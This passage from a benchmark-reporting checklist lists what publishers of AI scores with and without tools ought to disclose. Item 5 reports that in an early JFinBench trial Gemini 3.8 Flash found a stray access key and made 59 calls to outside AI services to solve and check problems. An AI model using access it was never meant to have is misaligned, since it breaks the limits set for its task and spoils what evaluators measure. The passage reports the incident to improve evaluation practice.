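3. The reasoning effort and token limit in each run, and how many attempts ended without an answer. Kimi K3 scored 79.9 without tools at its highest effort and 72.5 at its lowest, so comparing the lower score with its tool-permitted 91.0 would stretch the gap from 11.1 points to 18.5.
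4. The tools, the harness and its version, the number of agents, and the limits on time, turns and tokens. If the publisher tried several harnesses, it should give the score for each, as Sugiura and colleagues do.
5. Everything the tools could reach. In an early JFinBench trial, the researchers accidentally left a working access key in the test environment and left out an image that one question required. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the key and made 59 calls to outside AI services, asking other models to solve the problem and check its calculations. Nobody had forbidden this, and the researchers excluded the trial from their results, but a score obtained that way would have measured several models.
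6. The blocked sites, the rules about searching for answers, the method of reviewing transcripts, and the number of copied answers and how they were scored.
7. The number of attempts at each question, the standard error of the gap, and the four counts from comparing the two runs question by question. Results for individual questions would be better still, because readers could then calculate the gap for the types of question that matter to them.
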